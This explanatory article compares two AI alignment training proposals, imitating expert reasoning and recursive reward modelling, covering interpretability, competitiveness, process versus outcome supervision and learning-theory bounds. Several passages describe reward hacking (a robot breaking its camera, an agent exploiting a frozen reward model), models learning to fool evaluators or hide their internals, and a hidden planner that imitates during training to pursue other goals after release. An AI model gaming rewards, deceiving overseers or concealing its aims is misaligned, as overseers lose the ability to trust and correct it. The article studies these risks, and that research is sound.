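# Imitating expert reasoning versus recursive reward modelling: interpretability, trust and economic competitiveness

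## The two training methods and the 2018 comparison

Imitating expert reasoning and recursive reward modelling (RRM) are two proposals for training AI systems on tasks whose results people find hard to judge. Imitating expert reasoning trains a model to reproduce the steps an expert takes to reach an answer, including steps the expert would normally leave unspoken. RRM rewards a model for results that people judge to be good, and people make these judgements with the help of models already trained on simpler tasks.

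Leike, Krueger and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind proposed RRM in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) as an approach to the alignment problem, which is how to create agents that behave as their user intends. Near the end of the paper they discussed several alternatives, including imitating expert reasoning, which they compared with RRM in two sentences. They wrote that imitation aims at better interpretability and greater trust but might not be economically competitive, and they ran no experiment to test this.

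Interpretability here means the degree to which people can work out how a model reached its output. A training method is economically competitive if its capability and cost are comparable to those of other methods. Leike and colleagues wanted this property because people have an incentive to build an unaligned system if an aligned one costs more or performs worse. They used "trust" to mean confidence, based on evidence such as tests or inspection of the model, that an agent is sufficiently aligned.

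### Copying and rewarding

Both methods train a policy, the model that produces answers or actions. They differ in how training uses information from people.

In supervised learning, developers give the model example inputs and the outputs they want. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to those outputs. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model already trained on a large body of text. The procedure is a form of imitation learning when the examples record what a person did, and is called distillation when they come from another model or a slower system.

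Reinforcement learning trains a policy without giving it outputs to copy. The policy acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward arrives only at the end of a game of Go, the learning algorithm has to work out which moves led to it, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Developers can use a game's score as the reward, but they need another source of reward for tasks that have no score, such as writing a research paper or running a business.

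A reward model fills that gap. People judge samples of the policy's output, for example by saying which of two they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. It can then score far more output than people could read. *OpenReward* (2025) distinguishes two current designs: a scalar reward model, which puts a classifier on top of a language model and returns a number, and a generative one, which reasons in words before it outputs a preference.

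The weakness of any such arrangement is reward hacking, in which a policy gets high reward in ways the designers did not intend. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it detects no trash. The robot could break its own camera and keep collecting reward in a dirty room. Learned reward models have the same problem. Leike and colleagues reproduce an earlier Atari experiment in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's reward-model score rose while its actual game score collapsed. They therefore want the user to keep giving judgements while the policy trains, so that the reward model can be corrected as the policy finds loopholes.

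### The pineapple question

Leike and colleagues illustrate the imitation of expert reasoning with the question "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" Nobody keeps a count, so an expert would make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from quantities that are each easier to guess. The expert would ask what the population of Denmark is, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage.

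The system answers each subquestion by calling itself. It may split a subquestion further; annual consumption, for instance, could lead to questions about imports and waste. It then combines the answers. If six million people each ate two pineapples a year, and each pineapple spent a month in storage, Denmark would hold about a million at any moment (6 million × 2 × 1/12; the figures are illustrative). More generally, the system receives a question Q, asks subquestions Q<sub>1</sub>, …, Q<sub>k</sub>, and builds the answer A from their answers.

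The model copies the expert's procedure, which consists of choosing subquestions and combining their answers. The expert decides how finely to divide it. A model trained this way starts out imitating how one expert works, and Leike and colleagues list three ways to improve it beyond that.

1. Run many copies in parallel, or run the model faster than a person thinks.
2. Train a new model to predict the answer to a question directly, without expanding the subquestions. They compare this with game-playing programs, in which a network learns to estimate the result of a long search through possible moves.
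3. Make the reasoning more coherent under reflection, for example by searching for inconsistencies in what the expert does and resolving them.

The training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* fits poorly with the hope for interpretability. One model learns to imitate the expert's decisions about what to ask next and how to combine the replies. With help from copies of a second model, it then generates pairs of questions and answers, and the second model, which is the final product, trains on those pairs alone. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is discarded "as an artifact of training", and that the final model will generally not follow it when it answers. They count this as a strength, since splitting a problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole.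 But the final model returns only an answer, so a reader who wants to know how it was reached can inspect subquestions only in the slower system that generated the training pairs.

### Recursive reward modelling and the fantasy novel

RRM repeats ordinary reward modelling on harder and harder tasks. In step 1, the user trains an agent A<sub>1</sub> on a task simple enough to judge unaided. In each later step k, the agent A<sub>k−1</sub> helps the user evaluate A<sub>k</sub>'s output. The user's assisted judgements train a reward model, and reinforcement learning trains A<sub>k</sub> to score well on it. The assistance can be background information, a summary of a large amount of data, a solution to a sub-problem the user has chosen, or an interpretation of A<sub>k</sub>'s internals.

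The worked example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Judging one draft means reading a whole book, and reinforcement learning needs a great many judgements, so an assistant helps the user by extracting the plot, checking spelling and grammar, summarising character development and assessing the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the assistant with reward modelling too. The user can then judge the novel with the help of the assistant's summaries and checks, without knowing how to write one.

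Recursive reward modelling requires the user to split the evaluation without leaving anything out, because the agent may push any neglected aspect of the novel in an arbitrary direction. It also requires that errors not accumulate from one agent to the next, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether they do. The user's share of the work shrinks at each step, so a mistake by an early assistant could pass through several rounds of training before a person can notice it.

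The 2018 procedure is distinctive because trained agents help a person evaluate, and the person's judgement then trains the next reward model. Later authors sometimes use the name RRM more loosely. *Confirmation bias* (2025), for instance, summarises it as a scheme in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, which is true of any reward model.

### The assumption that judging is easier than doing

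RRM depends on what Leike and colleagues call Assumption 2, that for many of the tasks we care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. "Easier" can mean needing less labour or fewer insights, and they also draw an analogy with complexity theory. If the assumption holds, users can train agents to do things they could not do themselves, and the recursion can extend to harder tasks.

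They note that the assumption fails when there are very few possible outcomes, as with a yes-or-no question, because looking at the answer tells the user almost nothing about whether it is right. They think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one. The pineapple question is close to the yes-or-no case. A bare figure of one million is hard to judge without redoing the estimate, but fairly easy to judge with its three subquestions attached. RRM can therefore need explanations just to evaluate answers, at least when the answers are short.

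Leike has continued to defend the assumption, though not as a universal law. His later essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* calls it "a very general principle that holds across many domains". In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he conceded counterexamples: encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He argued that exceptions matter only if they involve something we are interested in, and claimed that the assumption holds for academic research, including alignment research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others, so the assumption may not hold equally well across the field.

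### What the 2018 paper claims

Leike and colleagues compare the two methods cautiously. They write that training a model on expert reasoning "aims to achieve better interpretability and greater trust" than RRM, which describes the method's purpose and is not a finding. They also write that learning expert reasoning "might not be economically competitive" with RRM, depending on the quality of the expert's reasoning and on whether judging a result is easier than producing it for that particular task (their Assumption 2).

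They argue only briefly for greater trust, saying that if we believe the expert's reasoning is aligned with the user, we could hope that an improved copy of it is aligned too. They do not spell out an argument for interpretability, but the obvious one is that a system which splits questions as a person would leaves a record people can follow. A language model leaves a similar record in its reasoning trace (also called chain of thought), the intermediate text it writes before its answer. Such a record is only useful if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. A model could learn to write steps as an expert would and still reach its answers in some other way.

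RRM offers its own grounds for trust. Because the reward model is separate from the policy, developers can check it against the user's judgements and find out what the policy is being rewarded for. Leike and colleagues expect the reward model to be easier to interpret and debug than the policy if Assumption 2 is true. Understanding the reward model shows developers what the training encourages, whereas the expert's subquestions in imitation are supposed to show how a particular answer came about. A good reward model does not guarantee a good policy, because training can stall or explore too little and so fail to produce the behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

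Most of the paper's economic case against imitation comes from an earlier passage about copying human behaviour in general. Demonstrations have to come from experts in the task, while non-experts can often supply feedback. The insight that solves a problem, such as an analogy with a distant field, may barely show in the expert's actions. Learned reward functions may carry over to new situations better than learned behaviour. Even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it copies. Leike and colleagues conclude that imitation learning is "unlikely to be competitive" in the longer term, though it might serve as a stepping stone.

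They are less critical of expert *reasoning*, and two of these objections apply only partly to it. Experts who write out their unspoken steps reveal some of the reasoning that their actions hide, and the three improvements are meant to make the model better than the experts it imitates. Data is still expensive, and may be more so, because writing out every step takes longer than doing the task. This may be partly offset because learning to split questions should need far fewer examples than learning to answer them, a pattern Christiano and colleagues found in their first amplification experiments on artificial tasks.

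The two conditions also imply that imitation should do well where the expert reasons well and outcomes are hard to judge, because RRM loses its main advantage when evaluating a result takes about as much work as producing it. A policy that searches freely for rewarded results should outperform one that copies the expert where the expert reasons badly and good results are easy to recognise.

RRM requires only outcome evaluation, a judgement of the final result. Leike and colleagues write that users also "have the *option* to provide feedback on the cognitive process", meaning they can judge or correct the steps that led to the result, but that such feedback might be difficult to give if the policy is not very interpretable. They also suggest that assistants might help interpret the new agent's internals. Whether RRM can include process feedback would then depend on how well the assistants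 do this.

### How different the methods are

Vika (2018) announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai asked whether it was simply part of Paul Christiano's existing programme. Leike replied that when his group developed RRM, it had understood amplification "to be quite different", namely as the method the paper ended up calling imitating expert reasoning. He then counted both methods as instances of amplification, and added that it was not obvious to him what would not count.

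Christiano replied by defining iterated amplification as a combination of two procedures. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task and calling the agent on each piece. Distillation uses the resulting strong expert to train an efficient agent. The output of each procedure feeds the other. He wrote that RRM fits this framework, though he understood that the DeepMind group had reached it mostly independently.

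The two replies are compatible. Christiano describes the methods in general enough terms that they share a structure, and Leike describes how they differ within it. A commenter in the same thread had taken RRM to mean that agents split up the task itself, for instance adding 1+2+3+4 by first adding 1+2 and 3+4, and asked how such a sum would fit the paper's analogy with formal logic. Leike answered in another reply that the sum sounded like an example of imitating expert reasoning. RRM splits up only the evaluation of the task. One agent proposes a plan, a second names the plan's largest weakness, and the person decides how serious that weakness is and judges the plan accordingly.

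Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes RRM as a form of amplification. If all the agents in the sequence are versions of one model at different times, a person who consults the current version acts as overseer for the next. Hubinger distinguishes three ways for the next version to learn from that overseer: it can imitate the overseer's answers, maximise the overseer's approval at each single step, or, as in RRM, maximise a reward learned from the overseer's feedback. The first method differs from imitating expert reasoning, because a model can copy answers without copying anybody's reasoning.

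### Two questions that the comparison merges

Training methods can differ in whether people supervise the steps or the results, and in whether the policy copies what people supply or receives it as reward. Writers on the subject often treat these two distinctions as one. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an introduction to splitting reasoning into small tasks, places all systems on a single spectrum. The process-based end has decompositions that people can understand, with direct supervision of the steps, and the outcome-based end has end-to-end optimisation, with supervision of final results. This spectrum leaves out the difference between copying and rewarding. The table shows the two distinctions separately.

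| | The policy copies the signal | The policy receives the signal as reward |
|---|---|---|
| **People supervise steps** | A model learns to reproduce an expert's subquestions about Danish pineapples and the way the expert combines the answers | People mark the steps of a solution to a maths problem as correct or incorrect, and a reward model trained on those marks scores new steps |
| **People supervise results** | A model learns pairs of questions and final answers, without the working in between | A user judges a finished novel with the help of an assistant that summarises the plot, as in RRM |

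Imitating expert reasoning and RRM occupy opposite corners, so comparing them varies two things at once. If the imitator turned out easier to understand, the cause could be that it learned steps, or that no reward pushed it towards strange solutions. Neither method is confined to its corner. Distilling the expert's reasoning into a model that answers directly moves imitation to the lower left, and the optional process feedback extends RRM into the upper right.

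Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give real examples for much of the table. They used school maths problems that come with written solutions. Fine-tuning a model on those solutions copies steps, and they note that the outcome-based version would use only the final answer as its target. To reward steps, they asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each of the model's solutions, then labelled every step before it correct and every step from there on incorrect. They trained a reward model on these labels. The policy then proposed 96 candidates for each step, and the reward model picked the best one to continue from.

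The policy was then trained on the selected solutions by ordinary supervised learning. This procedure, called expert iteration, blurs the distinction between the table's columns because the policy learns by imitation, but from solutions selected using the reward. One of the paper's main comparisons also involves methods that differ in both row and column, since it compares models that imitate human-written solutions with models trained on whether their final answers are correct.

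That last kind of training has become important evidence in this debate, but it is not RRM. The answers to the maths problems are all whole numbers, so a program can check whether the characters in the model's answer match the reference. Reinforcement learning against this check is fully outcome training, because the reward doesn't depend on the steps. But no person judges the result, no assistant helps, and a persuasive argument cannot make the check accept a wrong number. Christiano and colleagues distinguish tasks with an "algorithmic" training signal, such as winning at Go, from tasks that a person can judge and tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system. RRM is meant for tasks beyond human scale, while automatic checking is available only for those with an algorithmic signal.

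Experiments with automatically checked answers therefore bear on the 2018 comparison only in part. They can show how rewarding results alone affects a model's written reasoning, and how much capability such training adds for the resources it uses, but not whether people with assistants judge novels or research papers accurately, or whether errors build up from one assistant to the next. Rewarding steps has a similar limit. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that results in mathematics favour step-scoring reward models where someone can verify each step, but that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such labels. It concludes that ranking debate, RRM and step-scoring reward models for agents in production would be premature on the available evidence.

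## Conceptual arguments about safety and competitiveness

Imitating expert reasoning may be safer than recursive reward modelling for two independent reasons. First, a policy trained only on demonstrations receives no reward, so training never pushes it to exploit an evaluator's flaws. Second, people who supervise each step of a task need not rely on a final result that may only look good. Critics doubt that either feature provides as much safety as proponents claim, and they expect both kinds of training to limit capability too much.

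### Copying and flawed evaluators

Reward hacking can occur whenever an evaluator gives high scores to some kind of bad answer. A policy that tries enough answers will eventually produce one of that kind and be rewarded for it, even without any intent to deceive. Training a policy to copy demonstrations does not involve scoring its answers, so the evaluator's error does not affect it.

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes the appeal of copying by imagining a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. The copycat would not plot to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano rejects the idea, but *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends a version of it. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that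 did both would be easy to tell from a person, so they conclude that an advanced imitator is unlikely to do so. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible. Their conclusion covers only extinction, and an imitator that never caused it could still copy an expert's bad medical advice.

Hubinger applies the argument to iterated amplification, where the overseer is a person who consults the current model. He compares training the model to copy the overseer's answers (imitative amplification) with training it to maximise the overseer's approval (approval-based amplification). The two differ most clearly in the limit of perfect training. A perfect imitator behaves like a person consulting another perfect imitator, and so on, forming a vast tree of people answering each other's questions. Christiano named this tree HCH, for "Humans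 Consulting HCH". No real training run reaches this limit, because it would take infinite data and an infinitely large model. But because the tree contains only people, designers can reason about what it would do and can instruct its members.

In the approval-based tree, people alternate with models, and each model maximises the approval of a person who is consulting an older model. Training thus rewards each model for fooling that person. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to produce a safety guarantee for such a tree, and he finds the corresponding tree for RRM just as hard to predict. He adds that a model which games approval might learn to obscure its internals if approval depends partly on inspecting them. This is a more specific reason than the 2018 paper gave for expecting imitators to be easier to interpret. In RRM's favour, he says that reward modelling might produce better assistants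 for inspecting models, which would make oversight easier.

An overseer can turn approval back into imitation by writing an answer before seeing the model's and then rating how close the two are. Hubinger doubted this would work in practice, because seeing the model's answer could change how the overseer thinks about the rating.

The case for imitation depends on the people in the tree not searching for high-scoring answers themselves. If a person asked a subquestion such as "Which of all possible replies would I rate highest?", the process that the model copies would be exposed to the blind spot too. Designers could forbid such searches, but the system would lose some capability. Hubinger accepted this, and said that a tree of carefully instructed people was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. Christiano thought that competitive systems would have to search for the highest-scoring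 action when in use, so their designers would need a robust evaluator however they trained them. The person he was answering replied that an overseer who searches deliberately can adapt the search to the situation, for instance by testing fewer candidates, whereas reinforcement learning searches blindly under safeguards fixed in advance. On that view, copying reduces a system's exposure to a flawed evaluator but doesn't remove it, and the reduction is largest on tasks that need little search.

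### Imperfect copies

In *Against mimicry* on Arbital, Christiano illustrates his objection to mimicry with a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but only in ten seconds, and it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. If fast and slow stacking count as different behaviours and the robot fails with probability q, the chance that it and the person do the same thing in a given trial is 0.05q. This is largest when q = 1, so by this measure the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Christiano notes that other natural measures, such as how hard it is to tell the robot from the person, lead to the same result.

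What the person wants is slow, successful stacking, which no demonstration contains. A judge who scored results would reward it immediately.

Christiano later said he was mostly thinking of models that imitate an amplified overseer. The overseer grows more capable with each round and will eventually give answers that the trained model cannot represent. According to a participant in an email discussion with Christiano and Hubinger, Christiano considered this a big problem for imitative amplification, because the model would need a sophisticated notion of which worse answer counts as "close" to the overseer's. The participant suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, making them harder until the model stopped learning and then making them easier again. Christiano did not reply to this suggestion. The problem should be less severe for a model that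 copies individual subquestions, since a fairly weak model can reproduce each one, but it returns when developers distil the whole tree into a model that answers directly.

An imperfect copy might also be dangerous. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that a model trained to imitate human decisions will probably learn something close to human planning, but not identical to it. For example, a person may plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model might learn to plan without that limit. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model capable enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish human plans from optimal ones, particularly as its training data contain no optimal plans of that kind. Krueger had suggested in an earlier comment that neural networks learn through sudden general insights, which they then refine. If so, there could be a dangerous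 period when the model has learned to plan but has not yet learned the human limits on planning. Both positions are conjectures about how neural networks learn.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss a hidden planner that imitates people during training so that it can pursue other goals after release. They argue that such a planner would add nothing to the imitation except the decision to go ahead with it, so training would tend to replace the planner with something simpler. They admit that this argument is inconclusive and depends on the model's architecture.

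Even a perfect copy would inherit the expert's faults. Hubinger concedes that people in the HCH tree might carry out a misaligned policy, accidentally or on purpose. One critic pointed out that human society, which is also a group of people, often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

### Supervising steps

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) gives the fullest version of the argument about steps. Ought, which developed the AI research assistant Elicit, describes a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based systems and argues for the process-based end. The argument applies to rewarding steps as well as copying them, because people can supervise steps through either feedback or demonstrations.

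Ought's first reason is that some results arrive too late to train on. Checking a forecast about a vaccine's long-term effects could take thirty years, and training a model would require many such checks. People trust some work without having seen results from similar work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to deploy successfully because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it. Ought suggests treating a literature review the same way. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, check each study's population and risk of bias, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. People could demonstrate or judge each step quickly.

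This is a stronger reason against training on measured results than against RRM. With RRM, a person helped by AI assistants would judge the thirty-year forecast as soon as an agent wrote it. But to judge it well, the person would have to examine its evidence and assumptions, and so would be evaluating the process behind it. Ought's example of a business adviser falls between the methods. The adviser imitates decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools for evaluating them, while the outcome-based version trains on later profits.

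Ought also calls supervising process "safety by construction". An outcome measure is a proxy that cannot fully distinguish what is good from what seems good, and a capable enough system will exploit the difference, if necessary by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If developers choose each component because they have reason to think it will do its own job well, the system has no overall score to game. Ought contrasts such a system with MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. Training adjusts all of MuZero's networks together to predict rewards and choose good moves, so even the network that seems to model how the game develops need not represent it in a way a person could follow.

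The claim depends on being able to divide long tasks into short ones that make sense separately, which Ought calls the fundamental problem, and on the components being small enough to hide little. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* objects that each written step is itself the outcome of hidden computation, so calling the list of steps a process is "almost a shell game". A model might use that computation to work out how to mislead the reader. Ought's answer is to limit the amount of hidden computation between steps. The counterargument is that a model restricted tightly enough to be safe might be unable to do much useful work.

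The essay's main complaint is about this loss of capability, often called an alignment tax. It considers a version of process supervision in which an auditor scores a proposed step without carrying it out, and training uses that score alone. The essay gives several examples of what such a system would miss:

- An AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel bolts. To know that this is the one useful step among a thousand similar ones, the auditor would have to understand most of the design work so far.
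- An AI proposes buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is uncertain about the rules. The auditor cannot tell whether it really is uncertain, so training cannot favour purchases that would resolve real confusion.
- In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a famous move, number 37, that human teachers would have discouraged. An auditor who had to approve moves in advance would probably have rejected it.

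These examples are about rewarding steps, but imitation has the same limitation, because an imitator of human Go players would not have played move 37 either. RRM avoids this limitation only if the evaluator can see the outcome. An evaluator who judges a plan before anyone carries it out has much the same difficulty as the auditor. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* applies its pessimistic conclusion only to future systems based on a particular kind of reinforcement learning. It says that the conclusion may not hold for language models, and that the tax on the systems of its time might be zero or even negative.

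### Two kinds of competitiveness

Hubinger distinguishes training competitiveness from performance competitiveness, which the word "competitive" usually combines. Training competitiveness is about whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is about whether the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Leike and colleagues raised doubts about imitation on both counts: demonstrations are expensive, which affects training competitiveness, and an imitator cannot outperform the expert it copies, which affects performance competitiveness.

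Hubinger thinks training with imitative amplification is likely to be competitive on highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, though not on fine motor control. The method could still be uncompetitive if its models were too opaque to pass the safety inspections in his proposal. Its performance also depends on what a tree of people can do. If they can always break a hard task into easier ones, the method should be competitive, but some tasks may need flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce.

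Like Leike and colleagues, Hubinger sees a training advantage in RRM because it needs no demonstrations, and he adds that feedback could be more reliable. Because RRM rewards long sequences of actions, it may also solve credit assignment problems that single-step approval cannot. But it has to train one general model on many poorly defined tasks, and he leaves open how efficiently reward modelling can do this. In terms of performance, RRM can find ideas that no human would produce and learn long-term strategies, abilities he considers both useful and dangerous. If the models in the tree developed preferences about its final output, they might compete to control it, which would damage both performance and safety.

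Part of the disagreement is over whether a policy learns more from a judgement or a demonstration. Hubinger suggests that judgements may be the richer training signal if Assumption 2 holds, because imitation uses only an automatic measure of distance from the demonstration. He also offers a counterargument, that a strong language model could compute a fairly informative distance. A commenter objected that a score is a single number, while a demonstration contains the whole behaviour. That is true of each example, but a judge can give a high score to a good answer that nobody demonstrated, as with the slow robot.

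Relying on judgement can also reduce performance, because a model trained for approval may offer ideas that sound convincing but are useless. Developers will notice if these ideas fail quickly. Hubinger points out that if they take years to fail, the method will at first look much more competitive than it is. A developer choosing between methods on early results would then choose wrongly.

In Arbital's *How common is imitation?* (2016), Christiano wrote that the difficulty with scaling imitation techniques is not that they become dangerous but that "they may simply stop working", after which developers would replace or supplement them. A later objection explains why this might happen. AlphaZero discovered new chess strategies over millions of games against itself, but a model trained only to copy a player would not gain that ability to keep learning. Developers could restore the ability by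 training a model by imitation first and then letting it continue learning in some other way, but the argument that imitators are safe would no longer apply to it.

Despite these uncertainties, Hubinger argued for studying imitative amplification first because he thought its safety case was stronger, and he believed developers could probably tolerate a method that was less efficient by a constant factor. Imitation can also benefit from general progress in language modelling. His position is reasonable if the loss of efficiency really is a constant factor, but it does not address tasks that the copied process cannot do at all.

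### The pressure to optimise end to end

A system that starts out process-based may not stay that way. Ought describes process-based and outcome-based systems as two attractors, meaning that each tends to reinforce itself. A developer divides a system into sensible parts, tracks one measure of overall success, and then trains all the parts together to improve it. The measure goes up, but the parts drift from their original roles until nobody can interpret them separately. Ought gives WebGPT, a question-answering system that searches the web, as a partial example. WebGPT still writes search queries as a separate step, but it learns to write queries that lead to highly rated answers instead of imitating the queries people write.

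Ought suggests that a process-based system could resist the pressure to optimise for outcomes by checking its own actions. One part proposes each action with reasons, and another part checks the proposal. The checker refuses to adjust a component to improve the overall score if the component would lose its clear role. Ought concedes that this mechanism is narrower than the pull towards outcomes, since it protects only individual systems and assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components with and without a clear role.

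A commenter on the essay asked why the people maintaining such a system would keep the checker when removing it would improve the results they care about. The objection is serious because Ought's mechanism explains how a constraint could preserve itself inside the software but gives the owner no reason to want it. The same commenter suggested lower cost as a better reason. A company building a robotic arm could train a single network from camera images to motor commands, or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network. The second option could be much cheaper because many customers would share the cost of training the general networks. This assumes that training costs more than running the models. The second option also provides only coarse transparency, since each shared network could be as opaque inside as any other.

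Another commenter doubted that process-based systems stay understandable as they grow. Knowing what outcome a model was optimised for, and in what environment, may help people predict failures better than reading thousands of lines of human-written code that performs equally well. Inputs that expose the model's faults may also be easier to generate automatically, so limited human supervision might be better spent on specifying the outcome. The benefit of Ought's approach therefore depends on whether people can understand each part and still follow how the parts work together.

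In 2022 Ought believed process-based systems were ahead, but mainly because most software used little machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones. Ought also said that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. It thought impressive results from process feedback might change researchers' habits, and that transparency laws might help. Ought did not think process-based systems had to win in every field, as long as most systems were largely process-based when AI became transformative.

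The following year, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought made a more definite forecast in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). They wrote that process supervision was ahead for the time being because language models were too weak to do complex tasks in a single call. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" unless process supervision had scalable infrastructure to support it. They offered some of that infrastructure: a procedure for finding and refining the steps that fail, which raised accuracy on three research tasks, and a program that displays every call in a chain. They hoped that better models would carry out individual steps more reliably and eventually automate the refinement. But better models can also do more in a single call, which would remove process supervision's advantage.

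## Mathematical results on copying steps and judging results

Whether copying or rewarding will scale better depends partly on how fast errors grow as tasks get longer and on how many examples each method needs. Learning theory provides bounds on both. Language model training only roughly meets the assumptions behind these bounds, so they are more useful for identifying which features of a task favour each method than for predicting how a particular model will perform.

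### Copied errors and the length of a task

A policy that copies an expert learns only from situations the expert encountered. An expert estimating the number of pineapples in Denmark starts from a population of about six million. If the policy writes sixty million, it has to continue from a mistake that none of the demonstrations contain, and its next step is more likely to be wrong too.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a limit on how much worse a policy can do than the expert it imitates. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's choice at an average rate of ε per step in the situations the expert visits. The policy's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most εT². For 20 steps and a 2% error rate, the limit is 0.02 × 20² = 8, out of a possible 20.

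The length is squared because a longer task offers more chances to err and has more steps that one mistake can spoil. With an average error of 2% over 20 steps, the loss reaches the full 8 only if all the error falls on the first step. The policy would then err on that step 40% of the time and lose all 20 steps whenever it did (0.4 × 20 = 8). If the errors are spread evenly, the loss is at most 0.02 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 4.2, even if the policy never recovers from a mistake. Both figures are upper limits, so a real policy may lose less.

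Ross, Gordon and Bagnell described a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The policy attempts the task, the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the policy also trains on these corrections. The limit on the policy's total shortfall against the expert is then roughly uεT, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, T = 20 steps and an error rate ε of 2%, the limit is 0.4 instead of 8. The 2% is now measured on situations the policy reaches by itself, which may be harder, so the two limits may not describe equally good policies. If even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the limit returns to 8.

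These corrections take expert time, because the expert must read flawed attempts and work out how to continue them. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a preprint, studies learned verifiers that check each step given the steps before it. It proves that interaction with a verifier is necessary in general, by showing that a learner that copies fixed demonstrations needs more examples than one that interacts with a verifier.

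Copying fixed demonstrations is nevertheless less fragile than the quadratic bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster et al., 2024) analyses policies trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's choice a low probability. It assumes that the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's. The number of demonstrations needed then does not grow with the length of the task if two further conditions hold. The total reward must stay within a fixed range, as when a correct final answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, and the set of policies must not become harder to learn as the task gets longer. The second condition is plausible when a single model uses the same parameters to produce every step, since a longer demonstration then contains more steps to learn from. If every step has its own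 reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow linearly with the length of the task.

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026), another preprint, gives a short proof that helps explain why the square can disappear. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one predicts the other less well. The divergence between the expert's whole chain and the policy's equals the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over chains the expert produces. Learning each step to accuracy ε/M is therefore enough to learn a chain of M steps to accuracy ε. For 20 steps and a target of 0.1, each step needs an accuracy of 0.005, which is demanding, but the requirement tightens in proportion to the chain's length rather than its square.

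### Copying steps compared with copying answers

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, asked how much a learner gains from seeing the steps. In their model, an unknown rule repeatedly reads a string of symbols and adds one more, and after T additions the last symbol is the answer. One learner sees the whole chain for each training question, while the other sees only the answer. Both are then judged only on their final answers to new questions.

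The learner that sees whole chains needs at most (c/ε)(log 1/ε + log 1/δ) training questions, where ε is the error rate allowed on new questions, δ is the chance of an unlucky training sample, and c depends on the set of candidate rules. This bound does not depend on the chain length T. An earlier result by Joshi and colleagues had not ruled out slow, logarithmic growth with T. For the learner that sees only answers, the number of questions needed can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the set of rules. A 20-step problem might need no more examples than a one-step problem, or about 20 times as many. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no single measure of a set of rules can both identify when growth is slower than linear and bound its rate.

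The result supports copying an expert's steps over copying only the answers, but it is not evidence for or against RRM, because neither learner receives a reward. It assumes a deterministic rule and one correct output per question. Hanneke and colleagues note that this suits yes-or-no questions better than proofs, since a theorem can have many valid proofs. The candidate rules must also have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Without that restriction, some sets of rules need no examples for chains of even length but cannot be learned for chains of odd length, even from complete chains. The paper is a preprint from April 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

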